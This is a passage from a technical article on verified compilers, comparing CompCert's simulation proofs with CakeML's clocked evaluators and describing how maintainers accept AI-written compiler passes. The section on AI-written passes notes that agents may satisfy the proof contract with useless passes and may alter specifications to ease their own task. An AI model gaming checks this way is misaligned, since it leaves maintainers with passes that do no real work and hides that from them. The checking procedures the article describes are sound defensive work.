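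The pass obtained its knowledge from a dataflow analysis, which computes for each instruction facts that hold whenever execution reaches it. Here the fact at instruction 2 is x = 3. The author adds these facts to the relation, which then requires three things:

- Both programs are at the same instruction.
- All variables have the same values in both.
- These values satisfy the facts computed for that instruction.

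At instruction 2, the author can now use x = 3 to show that both programs set `y` to 12. The author must also prove that the third requirement still holds after every step. This requires a lemma about the analysis: if the values satisfy the facts at p and the program steps from p to q, then the new values satisfy the facts at q.

This lemma exposes faulty analyses. Suppose another part of the program sets `x` to 5 and jumps to instruction 2. Execution can then reach instruction 2 with `x` equal to 3 or 5, so a correct analysis must drop the fact x = 3. If the analysis keeps it, the replacement of `x * 4` is wrong, but the proof already fails at the jump, where x = 5 in the new state.

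Facts can also weaken the relation. After a pass deletes the unused division `r = 10 / n`, the variable `r` has a value in the source program that it lacks in the compiled one, so a relation that requires all variables to agree fails immediately. Another analysis computes which variables the rest of the program may still read, and the author can require agreement only on those. If that analysis missed a later `print(r)`, the proof would fail there, because the relation would not guarantee that both programs print the same number.

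A pass can also replace the division with a no-op instead of deleting it. The lock-step diagram then suffices, and a separate pass can remove the no-op later.

### From single passes to the whole compiler

Suppose one pass turns program P₁ into P₂, a second turns P₂ into P₃, and each has a forward simulation. A general lemma in CompCert combines the two into a forward simulation from P₁ to P₃. In the combined relation, a state of P₁ corresponds to a state of P₃ if some state of P₂ corresponds to both.

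The measures are harder to combine. When P₁ takes a step, there are three possibilities:

1. P₂ and P₃ both move. No measure has to decrease.
2. P₂ stands still, so P₃ does too. The first pass's measure decreases.
3. P₂ moves, but P₃ stands still. The second pass's measure decreases, while the first pass's measure may rise.

CompCert's lemma combines the two measures into a pair, with the second pass's measure first. One pair is smaller than another if its first entry is smaller, or if the first entries are equal and its second entry is smaller. In the third possibility, the second pass's measure might fall from 3 to 2 while the first pass's rises from 1 to 9. The pair then decreases from (3, 1) to (2, 9). Adding the measures wouldn't work, because their sum grows from 4 to 11. The second possibility, for example from (3, 1) to (3, 0), also decreases the pair. No sequence of such pairs can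 decrease forever.

The second pass's measure depends on the state of P₂, which the state of P₁ alone may not determine. In the general form of the record, the decreasing value is therefore an index for a pair of corresponding states. Leroy's 2009 measure on source states is a special case.

The combined theorem establishes only that some relation, order and index exist. The details of each pass appear only in its own proof, so one pass can use a memory extension and the next an injection. But both proofs must use the same semantics for the language of P₂, since otherwise they would be about different programs.

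CompCert's developers apply the lemma along the whole chain, which has 21 places for passes in version 3.17, according to Wang and colleagues. This produces the single forward simulation that they turn into a backward one.

Composition also lets an author divide a difficult pass into easier ones. In *Nanopass Back-Translation of Call-Return Trees for Mechanized Secure Compilation Proofs*, Thibault, Lenormand and Hriţcu (2025) needed to prove the correctness of a translation from records of attacks on a compiled program back to source programs that produce the same attacks. They had failed to produce a machine-checked proof for a single large translation, which required maintaining many invariants at once. They then split it into several small translations, gave each intermediate language its own semantics, and proved a forward simulation in CompCert's style for each. They report that they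 could check the result in Rocq "without too much effort", though they compare it only with their own failed attempts.

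## How does CakeML state and prove the same property?

CakeML's developers also prove refinement, but they write their semantics as evaluators rather than as rules for single steps. An evaluator is a function that takes a program and a starting state and returns an outcome and a final state. Owens, Myreen and colleagues (2016) advocate this style for compiler proofs in *Functional Big-step Semantics*. "Big-step" means that a single call of the evaluator runs a program to its outcome.

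### An evaluator with a clock

An ordinary interpreter cannot serve as such a function. HOL4 works with total functions, which return a value for every input, and an interpreter that runs `while 1 do skip` never returns. CakeML's developers solve this by adding a number to the state, the clock, and having the evaluator give up when the clock runs out. Here is an evaluator of this kind for a small language, simplified from the example in Owens and colleagues' paper:

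```
eval(skip, s)    = (Value, s)
eval(x := e, s)  = (Value, s with x set to the value of e)
eval(p1; p2, s)  = case eval(p1, s) of
                     (Value, s1) → eval(p2, s1)
                     other       → other
eval(while e do p, s) =
  if e is 0 in s then (Value, s)
  else case eval(p, s) of
    (Value, s1) → if the clock of s1 is 0 then (Timeout, s1)
                  else eval(while e do p, s1 with clock − 1)
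    other       → other
```

The clock goes down only when a loop starts again. In every other case the evaluator calls itself on a smaller piece of the program, which cannot continue forever. The proof that the evaluator always returns uses the pair of the clock and the program's size. Each call either lowers the clock or shrinks the program without raising the clock, so the pair decreases in the same sense as the pairs of measures in CompCert's composition lemma.

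CakeML's intermediate languages use function calls rather than loops for repetition. *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) shows the evaluator for one of these languages, in which every call reduces the clock by at least one unit and arithmetic leaves it unchanged.

A full evaluator has a third outcome, Fail, for errors such as reading a variable that has no value. An evaluator must return something in every case, so its author has to write down each such error and cannot leave out a rule the way CompCert's developers do.

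### Termination and divergence

The outcome of a run can depend on the starting clock:

| Starting clock | `x := 2; while x do x := x − 1` | `while 1 do skip` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Timeout | Timeout |
| 1 | Timeout | Timeout |
| 2 | Value | Timeout |
| 1,000,000 | Value | Timeout |

A timeout in one run does not show that the program diverges, because a larger clock might have been enough. Owens and colleagues therefore define the behaviour of a program by considering all possible clocks:

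- The program **terminates** if there is a clock for which the evaluator returns Value.
- It **diverges** if the evaluator returns Timeout for every clock.
- Otherwise it **fails**.

A lemma about the clock makes these definitions workable. If a run does not time out, then a run with k more units of clock has the same outcome and ends in the same state, with k more units left over. So a program that times out with some clock also times out with every smaller one.

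### Calls to the outside world

A mathematical function cannot read a sensor or wait for a key press, so CakeML's developers include an oracle in the state. For every external call, the evaluator takes the response from the oracle and adds the call to a trace.

The theorems hold for every oracle, so they cover both a run in which a sensor returns 3 and a run with a different oracle in which it returns 7. Once the oracle is fixed, CakeML's intermediate languages are deterministic, so a forward simulation is enough, as in Leroy's 2009 proof, which assumed a deterministic environment.

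For a program that terminates, the trace is in the final state. A program that diverges has no final state, only a different partial trace for each clock. Take `print(1); print(2); while 1 do print(3)`:

| Starting clock | Trace at the timeout |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 |

A larger clock never changes events that have already happened, so each trace is a prefix of the next. CakeML's developers define the trace of the whole execution as the least upper bound of these partial traces, the shortest trace that has all of them as prefixes. In this example, it is 1, 2 and then infinitely many 3s. If the loop printed nothing, it would be just 1, 2. CompCert's silent divergence and infinite reaction are therefore one kind of behaviour in CakeML, with a finite or an infinite trace.

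For languages that leave the order of evaluation open, Owens and colleagues use a second oracle, an infinite list of decisions about which part of an expression to evaluate first. The semantics collects the behaviours for all such lists. For example, the order in `(x := 1) + (x := 0)` determines the final value of `x`, so a loop that runs while `x` is not 0 may terminate or diverge. Their example compiler fixes the order, and they prove that the compiled program's behaviours are a subset of the source program's.

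The method has no comparable solution for concurrency. Threads take turns in the middle of a computation, but an evaluator fully evaluates one expression before starting another. Owens and colleagues suggest that workarounds may sometimes be possible but would change the definition of the semantics considerably.

### The theorem for one pass

Suppose a pass translates program p of language A into program q of language B. As in CompCert, the author defines a relation ~ between source and compiled states. Related states have the same clock and agree on the external calls made so far. The typical theorem then has this form:

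```
If    eval_A(p, s) = (r, s′), where r is not Fail,
and   s ~ t,
then  there is a number k such that
      eval_B(q, t with clock + k) = (r′, t′)
      with r ~ r′ and s′ ~ t′
```

The number k is extra clock for the compiled program, in case it uses more than the source program. The outcome r may be Timeout, and the relation between outcomes matches Timeout only with Timeout, so the theorem also covers runs that the clock cuts short. A single proof is therefore enough for both terminating and diverging programs.

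The proof is by induction on the evaluator of the source language. For each line of its definition, the author may assume the theorem for the calls that this line makes. Take a sequence p₁; p₂, which the pass translates to q₁; q₂, and suppose p₁ returns Value:

1. By assumption, q₁ matches p₁ with some extra clock k₁.
2. By assumption, q₂ then matches p₂ with some extra clock k₂.
3. The author gives the whole compiled program k₁ + k₂ extra units. By the lemma about the clock, q₁ runs as before and leaves k₂ units for q₂.

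If p₁ times out, q₁ also times out with k₁ extra units, and neither p₂ nor q₂ starts. Tan and colleagues report that tracking the extra clock complicates their proofs, so they design passes to avoid it where possible.

Once the induction is finished, preservation of divergence takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose p diverges. Then it times out with every clock c.
2. By the theorem, q times out with clock c + k, for some k that may depend on c.
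3. By the lemma, q also times out with the smaller clock c.
4. This holds for every c, so q diverges.

The clock, like the measure in CompCert, rules out passes that turn a program that loops forever into one that terminates. If a faulty pass replaces `while 1 do skip` with `skip`, its proof fails because the source program times out, while the compiled program returns Value however much extra clock it gets.

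Owens and colleagues compared this style with a conventional big-step semantics, which consists of inference rules. Their loop statement, which allows a `break`, takes six rules, and divergence needs a second set of rules with its own proof. Verifying a pass that simplifies loops and declarations took them 18 lines of proof with the evaluator and 43 with the rules. The comparison covers only one small pass and was made by people who advocate the evaluator. It also leaves out CompCert's small-step style, which doesn't need two sets of rules either.

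For most passes, Tan and colleagues then derive a simpler statement about whole programs. If the source program does not fail, the source and compiled programs have identical behaviours. These equations are easy to chain together.

### When the compiled program takes fewer steps

The pass theorem allows the compiled program to use more clock than the source program but not less, even though optimisations are often meant to reduce clock use.

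A clear example comes from CertiCoq, a compiler for the programming language inside Rocq. One of its passes translates programs to administrative normal form, in which every intermediate result has a name. The application of one variable to another, x₁ x₂, becomes

let r = x₁ x₂ in ret(r)

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, describes how the clock argument broke down on this program while a language model was writing the proof for the pass. CertiCoq's source semantics charges one step for the application and one for looking up each variable, which makes three. The target semantics charges one step for the application and one for looking up r, which makes two. (Both counts leave out the steps inside the called function.)

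| Starting clock | Source program | Translation | Translation with one tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| 2 | Timeout | Finishes | Timeout |
| 3 | Finishes | Finishes | Finishes |

With a clock of 2, the source program times out, so the theorem requires the translation to time out with some clock of 2 or more. The translation doesn't time out with any such clock, so the theorem is false for this pass, even though the translation computes the right result.

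CakeML's developers avoid the problem with an instruction called Tick, which uses up one unit of clock and does nothing else. The last column of the table shows how one tick would affect the translation. In CakeML itself, one pass that needs ticks is function inlining, which replaces a call with the body of the called function. Suppose `f(x)` returns `x + 1`. The call `f(3)` uses one unit of clock, while `3 + 1` uses none, so the pass produces `Tick (3 + 1)`. Constant folding does not need a tick, since neither `3 + 1` nor `4` uses any clock.

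Ticks become skip instructions in CakeML's assembly language, and a late pass deletes them so that they don't slow the program down. Because this pass again makes programs take fewer steps, Tan and colleagues proved it correct in the opposite direction, by showing that putting the skip instructions back does not change the program's observable behaviour. In this direction the program only gains steps, which extra clock can cover. They say this is the only proof in the compiler that runs against the direction of compilation.

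Paraskevopoulou did not repair the proof for CertiCoq's pass. She believes different step costs would make it work. She also points to resource invariants, a technique from earlier CertiCoq proofs that includes a condition on the two programs' costs in the relation between them. This condition can be weaker than the one that failed. To preserve divergence, it would be enough to show that the translation times out with at least half the source program's clock, because half the clock still grows without limit as the clock increases. The current theorem for the pass covers only terminating programs, so it would still hold if the translation made a diverging program stop.

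### Running out of memory

CakeML programs can use integers of any size and lists of any length, and the source semantics has no notion of a full memory. A real machine has a finite memory, so the compiled program may have to stop early. The question arises in the passes that lay out data and the stack in memory. For these passes, Tan and colleagues replace the equation between behaviours with a weaker statement, which the theorem about the whole compiler inherits:

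behaviours(machine code) ⊆ extend(behaviours(source program))

Here *extend* takes a set of behaviours and adds, for each finite prefix of each behaviour's trace, a behaviour that produces that prefix and then stops with an out-of-memory error. If the source program prints 1, then 2, and terminates, the machine code may do the same, or it may run out of memory before printing anything, after printing 1, or after printing both numbers. It cannot print 2 first or print a 3.

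A specification therefore carries over to the machine code only if it still holds when the program stops early. For example, "the program prints only prime numbers" carries over, but "the program prints a prime number and then terminates with exit code 0" does not.

Tan and colleagues point out that a compiler whose output always runs out of memory immediately would satisfy the theorem. Ordinary testing has to rule this out, as with Leroy's compiler that rejects every program. They ran 16 benchmark programs, three of which ran out of memory with a heap of 10 MB instead of the usual 1,000 MB. They think a stronger theorem would be hard to prove without putting implementation details into the source semantics.

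CompCert instead assumes infinite memory, so its theorem needs no exception for running out of memory. But real machines have finite memory, and the theorem doesn't cover a compiled C program that overflows its stack on one. CakeML's theorem guarantees less, but it covers this case and specifies what the program may have done up to that point.

Researchers have tried to narrow the gap for both CompCert and CakeML. Tan and colleagues describe Quantitative CompCert, a version of CompCert whose target semantics includes stack overflow. It comes with tools for proving, on the source program, how much stack space is enough. CakeML's publication list includes a 2020 paper on a verified space-cost semantics for CakeML programs.

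### The two theorems side by side

CakeML's theorem for the passes guarantees nothing about programs that fail, whereas CompCert's theorem still covers the events before the failure. But CakeML's compiler checks types first, and its developers proved that a well-typed program never fails. The theorem about the whole compiler therefore applies to every program the compiler accepts.

CakeML's proof also extends further down than CompCert's, to the bytes of machine code for five processor architectures. The theorem assumes that the code and its data are loaded correctly and that the rest of the system does not change CakeML's memory. In the machine-code semantics, another oracle may change any memory outside CakeML's region between instructions, as an operating system might. According to Myreen (2021), the proofs for some programs extend down to the hardware.

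Other compiler writers can build on this by translating their language to CakeML, as Lasnier, Yallop and Myreen (2026) did in *Brack* for a large part of Scheme. They derived their translation from a small-step semantics of Scheme and proved it correct in HOL4, which shows that a compiler can combine the two styles of semantics. Owens and colleagues had earlier proved that an evaluator and a small-step semantics give the same behaviours for their example language.

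| | CompCert | CakeML |
|---|---|---|
| Source language | Almost all of C | A dialect of ML |
| Style of semantics | Single steps of execution | An evaluator with a clock |
| Theorem about the whole compiler | Every behaviour of the compiled program is one of the source program's or improves on one that goes wrong | Every behaviour of the compiled program is one of the source program's or stops early after a prefix of its trace |
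| Memory limits | Memory is infinite, so programs never run out | Memory is finite, and programs may stop with an out-of-memory error |
| Last verified layer | Assembly code | Machine code, and for some programs the hardware |

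## What exactly must an AI-written pass prove?

Before work starts on a new pass for a verified compiler, the compiler's maintainers fix some parts of the development. Whoever writes the pass, whether a person or an AI agent, chooses the rest.

| Fixed in advance | Chosen by the author |
|---|---|
| The semantics of the input and output languages | The transformation |
| The theorem statement, with every definition it mentions | The program analyses behind it |
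| The axioms that the proof may use | The simulation relation and the measure |
| The neighbouring passes | Every lemma |

A maintainer who only wants to know whether the pass is correct doesn't need to read the right-hand column, because the kernel checks the proof. The left-hand column determines what the proof is about, so the author must not be able to change it.

The investment firm Paradigm runs a public contest on these terms. Its compiler Solidus, written in the proof assistant Lean, translates Yul, an intermediate language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, into the bytecode that Ethereum executes. Paradigm's *How it works* lists the files that contestants may not modify, including those for the compiler's entry point, its correctness theorems, the semantics, the version numbers of Lean and the Ethereum model, and the scripts that check and score submissions. Contestants may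 rewrite everything else, including all the passes and intermediate languages.

Paradigm can leave the intermediate languages open because the theorem about a whole compiler refers only to the source and target semantics. The same is true of CompCert's theorem. Wang and colleagues note that the guarantee of their Lean port does not depend on whether its intermediate languages correspond to those of the original. The reason to fix an intermediate language is practical. The proofs of the neighbouring passes use its semantics, so an author who changed it would have to repair them.

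### The theorem for an optimisation

Most of CompCert's optimisations work within one intermediate language, RTL. An RTL program consists of numbered instructions like those in the examples above, and it can use as many variables as it likes. For a new optimisation called `transf_program`, the author has to prove:

```
for all RTL programs p and tp,
  transf_program p = OK tp
    ⟹ forward_simulation (RTL.semantics p) (RTL.semantics tp)
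```

The theorem to prove is that if the pass returns a program, there is a forward simulation between the input and that program. A forward simulation holds if some suitable relation and order exist, so the theorem doesn't specify a relation or a measure. The same theorem applies to every pass within RTL because it doesn't depend on the purpose of the optimisation.

CompCert's developers prove this in two halves, with a relation `match_prog` between programs in the middle:

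```
transf_program p = OK tp  ⟹  match_prog p tp
match_prog p tp  ⟹  forward_simulation (RTL.semantics p) (RTL.semantics tp)
```

The author also defines `match_prog`. For a simple pass, it can just state that `tp` has the same functions as `p`, each transformed by the pass. This extra step is there to handle programs that consist of several files.

### Files compiled separately

C programmers usually compile each file separately and then link the results. A forward simulation for each file does not guarantee that the linked program is correct. Suppose a faulty pass finds functions that `main` cannot reach and replaces their bodies with `return 0`. This is harmless in a single-file program, since nothing calls those functions. But a library file has no `main`, so the pass replaces the body of every function in it. The forward simulation still holds for the library file, because a program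 without `main` has no initial state and there is nothing to simulate.

CompCert's *Module Linking* therefore adds a condition, called `TransfLink`, which every pass has to meet:

```
link p1 p2 = Some p,   match_prog p1 tp1,   match_prog p2 tp2
  ⟹ there is a tp such that  link tp1 tp2 = Some tp  and  match_prog p tp
```

If two source files link to form a program p, their compiled forms must link too, and the result must be an acceptable compilation of p.

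The faulty pass cannot meet this condition, however `match_prog` is defined. Let p1 be a library whose function `f` prints a number, and let p2 contain a `main` that calls `f`. In the linked source program `f` prints the number, while in the linked output it returns 0. The condition requires `match_prog` to hold between these two programs. The second half of the theorem then requires a forward simulation between them, but none exists.

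The condition uses a relation rather than a function because the pass may give different results before and after linking. An inlining pass that compiles one file has no access to the body of a function in another file, but it could inline that function if it ran on the linked program. Both outputs are correct, so `match_prog` has to hold for both. CompCert allows this by relating each function to its compiled form in the context of the file it came from.

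If a pass transforms each function separately, its author does not have to write a proof of the condition. CompCert already contains proofs for such passes, including those that use information from the rest of the file, and Rocq finds the right one automatically.

CompCert's theorem about separate compilation does not apply to some C programs, and no pass author can fix this. A function marked `static` is private to its file, so two files may each have their own static function named `helper`. CompCert's definition of linking does not cover this case, because it would require renaming one of the functions.

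### Connecting the pass to the compiler

The theorem about the pass has no effect until the compiler calls the pass and the theorem about the whole compiler includes it. Both changes belong in the file that CompCert's *Module Compiler* documents. Apart from importing the pass and its proof, the author makes four additions:

1. A call to the new pass in the function that compiles RTL programs.
2. An entry for its `match_prog` in the list of passes. Rocq accepts the entry only if the pass meets the linking condition and its languages fit those of its neighbours.
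3. A line in the proof that the compiler's output matches its input, citing the first half of the theorem.
4. A line in the proof that composes the forward simulations, citing the second half.

The proofs of the other passes and the statement about the whole compiler stay the same. If the new pass depends on a command-line option, the author also wraps it in a definition that requires the programs before and after the pass to be equal when the option is off. A general lemma then covers both settings.

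CakeML fixes the two evaluators and the usual theorem about runs with extra clock. The pass's author chooses the relation between states and where to put any ticks. For most passes, the author then derives that the source and compiled programs have equal behaviours. This also shows that the compiled program does not fail, which the next pass's theorem assumes.

### Dividing by two with a shift

Division is slow on most processors, so compilers replace it with faster instructions where they can. Suppose an agent writes a pass that replaces `y := x / 2` with `y := x >> 1`. Here `>>` is an arithmetic right shift, so `x >> 1` moves every bit of `x` one place to the right and fills the leftmost position with a copy of the sign bit.

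| `x` | `x / 2` | `x >> 1` |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| −4 | −2 | −2 |
| −3 | −1 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 |

Signed division in C rounds towards zero, while the shift rounds down. In eight bits, −3 is 11111101, and shifting it gives 11111110, which is −2, whereas dividing −3 by 2 gives −1. The results differ only for odd negative numbers. These make up a quarter of all 32-bit integers, so a test with random inputs would soon expose the error, but a test suite that only halves lengths, counts and array positions would never do so because those values aren't negative.

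The agent would probably begin the proof with the lock-step diagram and the relation "same instruction, same variable values". After the division, both programs must have the same value in `y`. With the names that CompCert's *Module Integers* gives to the two operations, the agent has to prove

∀ x, divs x 2 = shr x 1

It can split this into two cases. For x ≥ 0, the equation is true and the proof is short. For x < 0, the proof cannot be completed because the equation is false for −3, so the kernel will reject any argument for it.

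A different simulation relation doesn't help. Take a program that reads `x`, computes `y := x / 2` and prints `y`. On the input −3, the source program prints −1 and the compiled program prints −2, so no forward simulation exists between them.

The agent can repair the pass by adding 1 to negative numbers before the shift. The logical right shift `>>>` fills the vacated bits with zeros, so `x >>> 31` is 1 if the 32-bit number `x` is negative and 0 otherwise.

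```
Source program             Output of the corrected pass
1: y := x / 2,  then 2     1: t := x >>> 31,  then 8
                           8: t := x + t,     then 9
                           9: y := t >> 1,    then 2
```

The proof now needs this lemma about 32-bit integers:

∀ x, x / 2 = (x + (x >>> 31)) >> 1

There are three cases:

- If x ≥ 0, the pass adds 0. Division and shift both round x/2 down.
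- If x is negative and even, write x = 2k. Adding 1 gives 2k + 1, and the shift rounds this down to k, which is x / 2.
- If x is negative and odd, write x = 2k + 1. Division rounds k + ½ towards zero, which gives k + 1. Adding 1 to x gives 2k + 2, and shifting that also gives k + 1.

The addition cannot overflow because the compiled program adds 1 only to negative numbers. For −3, it computes −3 + 1 = −2 and shifts this right to get −1.

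One source step now corresponds to three compiled steps, so the agent also needs the plus diagram. The compiled program has a variable `t` that the source program lacks, so the relation can only require the two programs to agree on the source program's variables. The agent must prove that `t` is not one of those variables and that the numbers 8 and 9 were free.

These side conditions catch mistakes. To save a variable, the agent might use `y` in place of `t`. This works if `x` and `y` are different variables. But if the source instruction is `x := x / 2` and `x` is 7, the first compiled instruction overwrites `x` with 0, and the final result is 0 instead of 3. The proof fails at the second compiled instruction, where the agent has to show that `x` still has its original value.

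The agent has two other possible repairs. It can keep the plain shift but apply it only where an analysis guarantees x ≥ 0. It then has to prove the easy half of the original equation and prove that the analysis is right. Alternatively, it can use an operation that already rounds the right way. CompCert defines a shift called `shrx` as division by a power of two, so the equation for the pass is true almost by definition. The arithmetic then has to be proved for the later step that implements `shrx` with real instructions.

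### Passes that do nothing useful

An agent could also satisfy the theorem with a pass that returns an error for every program, because the theorem only applies when the pass returns a program. In CompCert, an error in any pass ends the compilation, so this pass would turn the whole compiler into Leroy's example of a compiler that rejects every program.

A pass that returns every program unchanged also satisfies the theorem. CompCert already includes a five-line proof of the necessary lemma, that every program simulates itself. An agent that aims only for an accepted proof may produce either of these passes, or one that handles a single trivial case and leaves everything else unchanged. Maintainers need further requirements to exclude such passes.

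The first is totality, meaning that the pass succeeds on every well-formed program. The easiest way to get it is through the type of the pass. In CompCert, constant propagation and the pass for tail calls return a program and have no way to return an error. Inlining and the elimination of common subexpressions can return one. For a pass of this kind, the maintainers can ask for a second theorem:

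∀ p, WellFormed(p) ⟹ ∃ tp, transf_program p = OK tp

Someone other than the pass's author has to define *WellFormed*, because the author could define it so that no program is well-formed. An optimisation within one language can nearly always be total, since it can return its input unchanged if the input contains something it cannot handle. Leroy suggests the same fallback when the output of an unproved optimisation fails a verified check. The check and fallback together can replace the proof of the pass.

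For a whole compiler, totality can conflict with the correctness theorem. Solidus's theorem rules out stack overflow in compiled programs, but as Paradigm explains, functions whose recursion depth depends on the input have no fixed limit on the stack they need. The compiler can't prove these functions safe, so it rejects them, and programmers have to use loops instead. A definition of well-formed programs for Solidus would have to exclude these functions.

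A second requirement is that the pass succeed on a collection of real programs. This is weaker than a totality theorem because it covers only those programs, but it also tests the pass together with the passes around it. A later pass may reject a correct program that this pass returns, and a totality theorem about this pass would not reveal the problem.

A pass that changes nothing can meet both requirements, so the maintainers also have to measure whether compiled programs become faster or smaller. A correctness theorem implies little about either. According to Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, the first version of Solidus produced almost three times as much bytecode as the standard compiler, solc, on Paradigm's test suite. Paradigm's contest scores compilers in gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. A submission takes the record if it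 reduces the total gas for a set of programs by at least 0.1%, or about 91,000 from the starting total of 90,698,381.

Whoever writes a pass should not know which programs will be used to measure it. Paradigm keeps its scoring programs private and publishes only the total score, so that contestants cannot tune their compilers to individual programs. Wang and colleagues let agents tune CompCert on the same benchmarks they used to compare the results. They found no code that recognised particular benchmarks, but acknowledge that they have not shown that the gains extend to other programs.

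### Accepting a submitted pass

A maintainer can combine these requirements into a procedure that starts with the contract and ends with the slow measurements. Much of the procedure follows Paradigm's rules and the checks that Wang and colleagues ran on their agents' work.

1. **Record the fixed parts.** Before the author starts, compute a hash of every fixed file (a short fingerprint that changes when the file does). The files include the semantics, the neighbouring passes, the version of the proof assistant and the test scripts.
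2. **Compare the hashes.** Do this on a machine that the submission cannot influence. Paradigm checks them once in public and again on a private machine without network access.
3. **Compare the theorem statements.** In CompCert, the theorem about the whole compiler is in the same file as the list of passes, which the author has to edit. A hash of that file will always change, so the maintainer must compare the statement itself or add the pass to the list personally.
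4. **Build the whole compiler with all its proofs.** Checking the new pass alone is not enough, because it may not fit into the chain.
5. **List the axioms behind the final theorem.** Solidus allows exactly Lean's three standard ones. This also excludes `sorry`, a placeholder with which Lean provisionally accepts a missing proof. For CompCert, the list should match that of the unmodified compiler, which assumes four logical axioms and some functions implemented outside Rocq.
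6. **Check that the pass runs.** An optional pass whose option is off by default satisfies every proof requirement and does nothing.
7. **Check for new failures.** Check the totality theorem if the maintainers asked for one, and compile the collection of programs. Everything that compiled before must still compile.
8. **Run the compiled programs.** Their output must match the expected results. This also tests the parts of the compiler that the theorem does not cover.
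9. **Measure.** Compare the speed or size of the compiled programs with the previous version, using programs the author has not seen. Limit the compilation time too, as Wang and colleagues did.

Paradigm claims that a submission needs no review for correctness if it passes the checks on files, proofs and axioms. This is true only as far as the fixed parts are correct, and Paradigm says in its announcement that it expects submissions could exploit subtle gaps in the formal verification.

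Some useful passes cannot keep to the contract. For example, an optimisation may need an instruction that RTL lacks, and adding it changes the semantics. A person then has to read the change and decide whether the theorem still means what it should. Paradigm faced such decisions throughout building Solidus, because the exact statement to prove became clear only late. People decided which changes to the specification were acceptable. In Paradigm's experience, agents that make this decision themselves tend to drift from the intended meaning or choose changes that make their own task easier.

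## What can a proved pass still get wrong?

A forward simulation compares the events of two programs, using a semantics for each language. It covers whole programs that are safe and single-threaded. A pass can meet every requirement of the proof and still cause harm that these definitions don't cover. Researchers have proved stronger theorems for most of these gaps, often by adding new kinds of events to the trace.

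### Running time and code size

If a pass adds a thousand no-ops after every instruction, the plus diagram still holds, because it sets no upper limit on the number of compiled steps. CakeML's theorem also holds, because the extra clock k can be any number.

Solidus at first produced large bytecode, which is a milder case. Paradigm excludes gas from the outputs that the theorem compares, but a transaction fails if it runs out of gas. Two compiled versions of a contract can therefore both satisfy the theorem even though one completes on the blockchain and the other fails.

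Some theorems do cover running time. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) lists an analysis of worst-case execution time that Blazy, Maronese and Pichardie formalised on top of CompCert. The European project CerCo wrote a C compiler for the 8051, a small 8-bit processor, that also reports how long the program will take to run. Its developers proved the reported times correct in a separate layer on top of the simulation proofs. They did not have time to verify the whole compiler, so they assumed some simulation results as axioms, similar to results that other projects had proved.

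### Stack space

Because CompCert's memory is infinite, its theorem also accepts a pass that doubles the size of every stack frame. To build Quantitative CompCert, which covers stack overflow, Carbonneaux, Hoffmann and colleagues (2014), in *End-to-End Verification of Stack-Space Bounds for C Programs*, added function calls and returns to the trace. If `main` calls `f` and then `g`, the trace is:

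```
call main, call f, return f, call g, return g, return main
```

At its deepest, the stack holds the frame of `main` and one other frame. The user can therefore prove this bound on the source program:

size(main) + max(size(f), size(g))

The sizes are unknown until the compiler lays out the frames. If they are 16, 40 and 24 bytes, the program needs 16 + 40 = 56 bytes. For functions without recursion, a verified analyser finds the bound automatically. Carbonneaux and colleagues tried their system on several programs, including the operating system kernel CertiKOS.

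Each pass's proof must now also show that the pass preserves the properties of these traces that matter for the stack. A pass can change the traces themselves. For example, inlining a function removes a call and a return.

### Secrets that leak through timing

An attacker who can measure how long a cryptographic program takes may be able to work out its secret key. Programmers guard against this by writing *constant-time* code, in which no branch or memory address depends on a secret. A correct compiler can still turn constant-time source code into machine code that isn't constant-time.

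For example, x86 processors have an instruction that converts signed 32-bit integers to floating-point numbers, but none for unsigned ones. CompCert 3.4 therefore translated the unsigned conversion into code like this:

```
if (x < 2^31) return signed_to_float(x);
else          return 2^31 + signed_to_float(x - 2^31);
```

The result is right, so CompCert's theorem holds. But the source program had no branch here, and if `x` is secret, the new branch leaks the highest bit of `x`.

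In *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020) replaced such branches with conditional moves, instructions that choose between two values without branching. They also added the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access to the trace as leaks. A program is constant-time if any two runs that differ only in their secrets produce the same leaks, and they proved that the modified compiler preserves this property.

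This definition compares two executions, but a simulation diagram follows only one, so the general proof method uses a cube that relates two source executions and two compiled ones. Barthe and colleagues found the cube unpleasant to work with and needed it directly for only one of 17 passes. For the others, they extended the existing simulation diagrams.

| Effect of the pass on leaks | Passes | Example |
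|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Recognising tail calls |
| Removes some | 5 | Reusing a value instead of reading it from memory again |
| Changes addresses according to the memory injection | 2 | Laying out stack frames |
| Changes or adds leaks in another predictable way | 3 | Generating assembly code |
| Reverses the outcome of some branches | 1 | Arranging blocks of code in a line |

A pass may remove a leak only if the decision to remove it does not depend on a secret. To prove this, the author predicts how many compiled steps will match each source step and shows that the prediction depends only on the point execution has reached, not on the values of variables.

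The extension took about half a person-year and added about 6,000 lines of specification and 7,500 lines of proof to CompCert's development, making it 14% larger. The theorem starts from Clight, a simplified form of C, because the method requires a deterministic source language.

*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) reports how much work it took to adapt the proofs of individual passes in another verified compiler, Bedrock2. Register allocation leaves leaks unchanged, and adapting its 1,353-line proof took 10 new lines. Dead-code elimination removes leaks. The developer deleted 160 of the 386 lines in its proof and added 140, along with 222 lines that define how the pass transforms leaks. One person adapted the compiler proof, working 18 hours a week for 38 weeks, but most of the project's time went into finding the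 right specification and proof strategy.

Even constant-time code can leak on processors that guess the outcome of a branch and run ahead. Patrignani and Guarnieri (2021), in *Exorcising Spectres with Secure Compilers*, discuss the standard example:

```c
if (y < size) temp = B[A[y] * 512];
```

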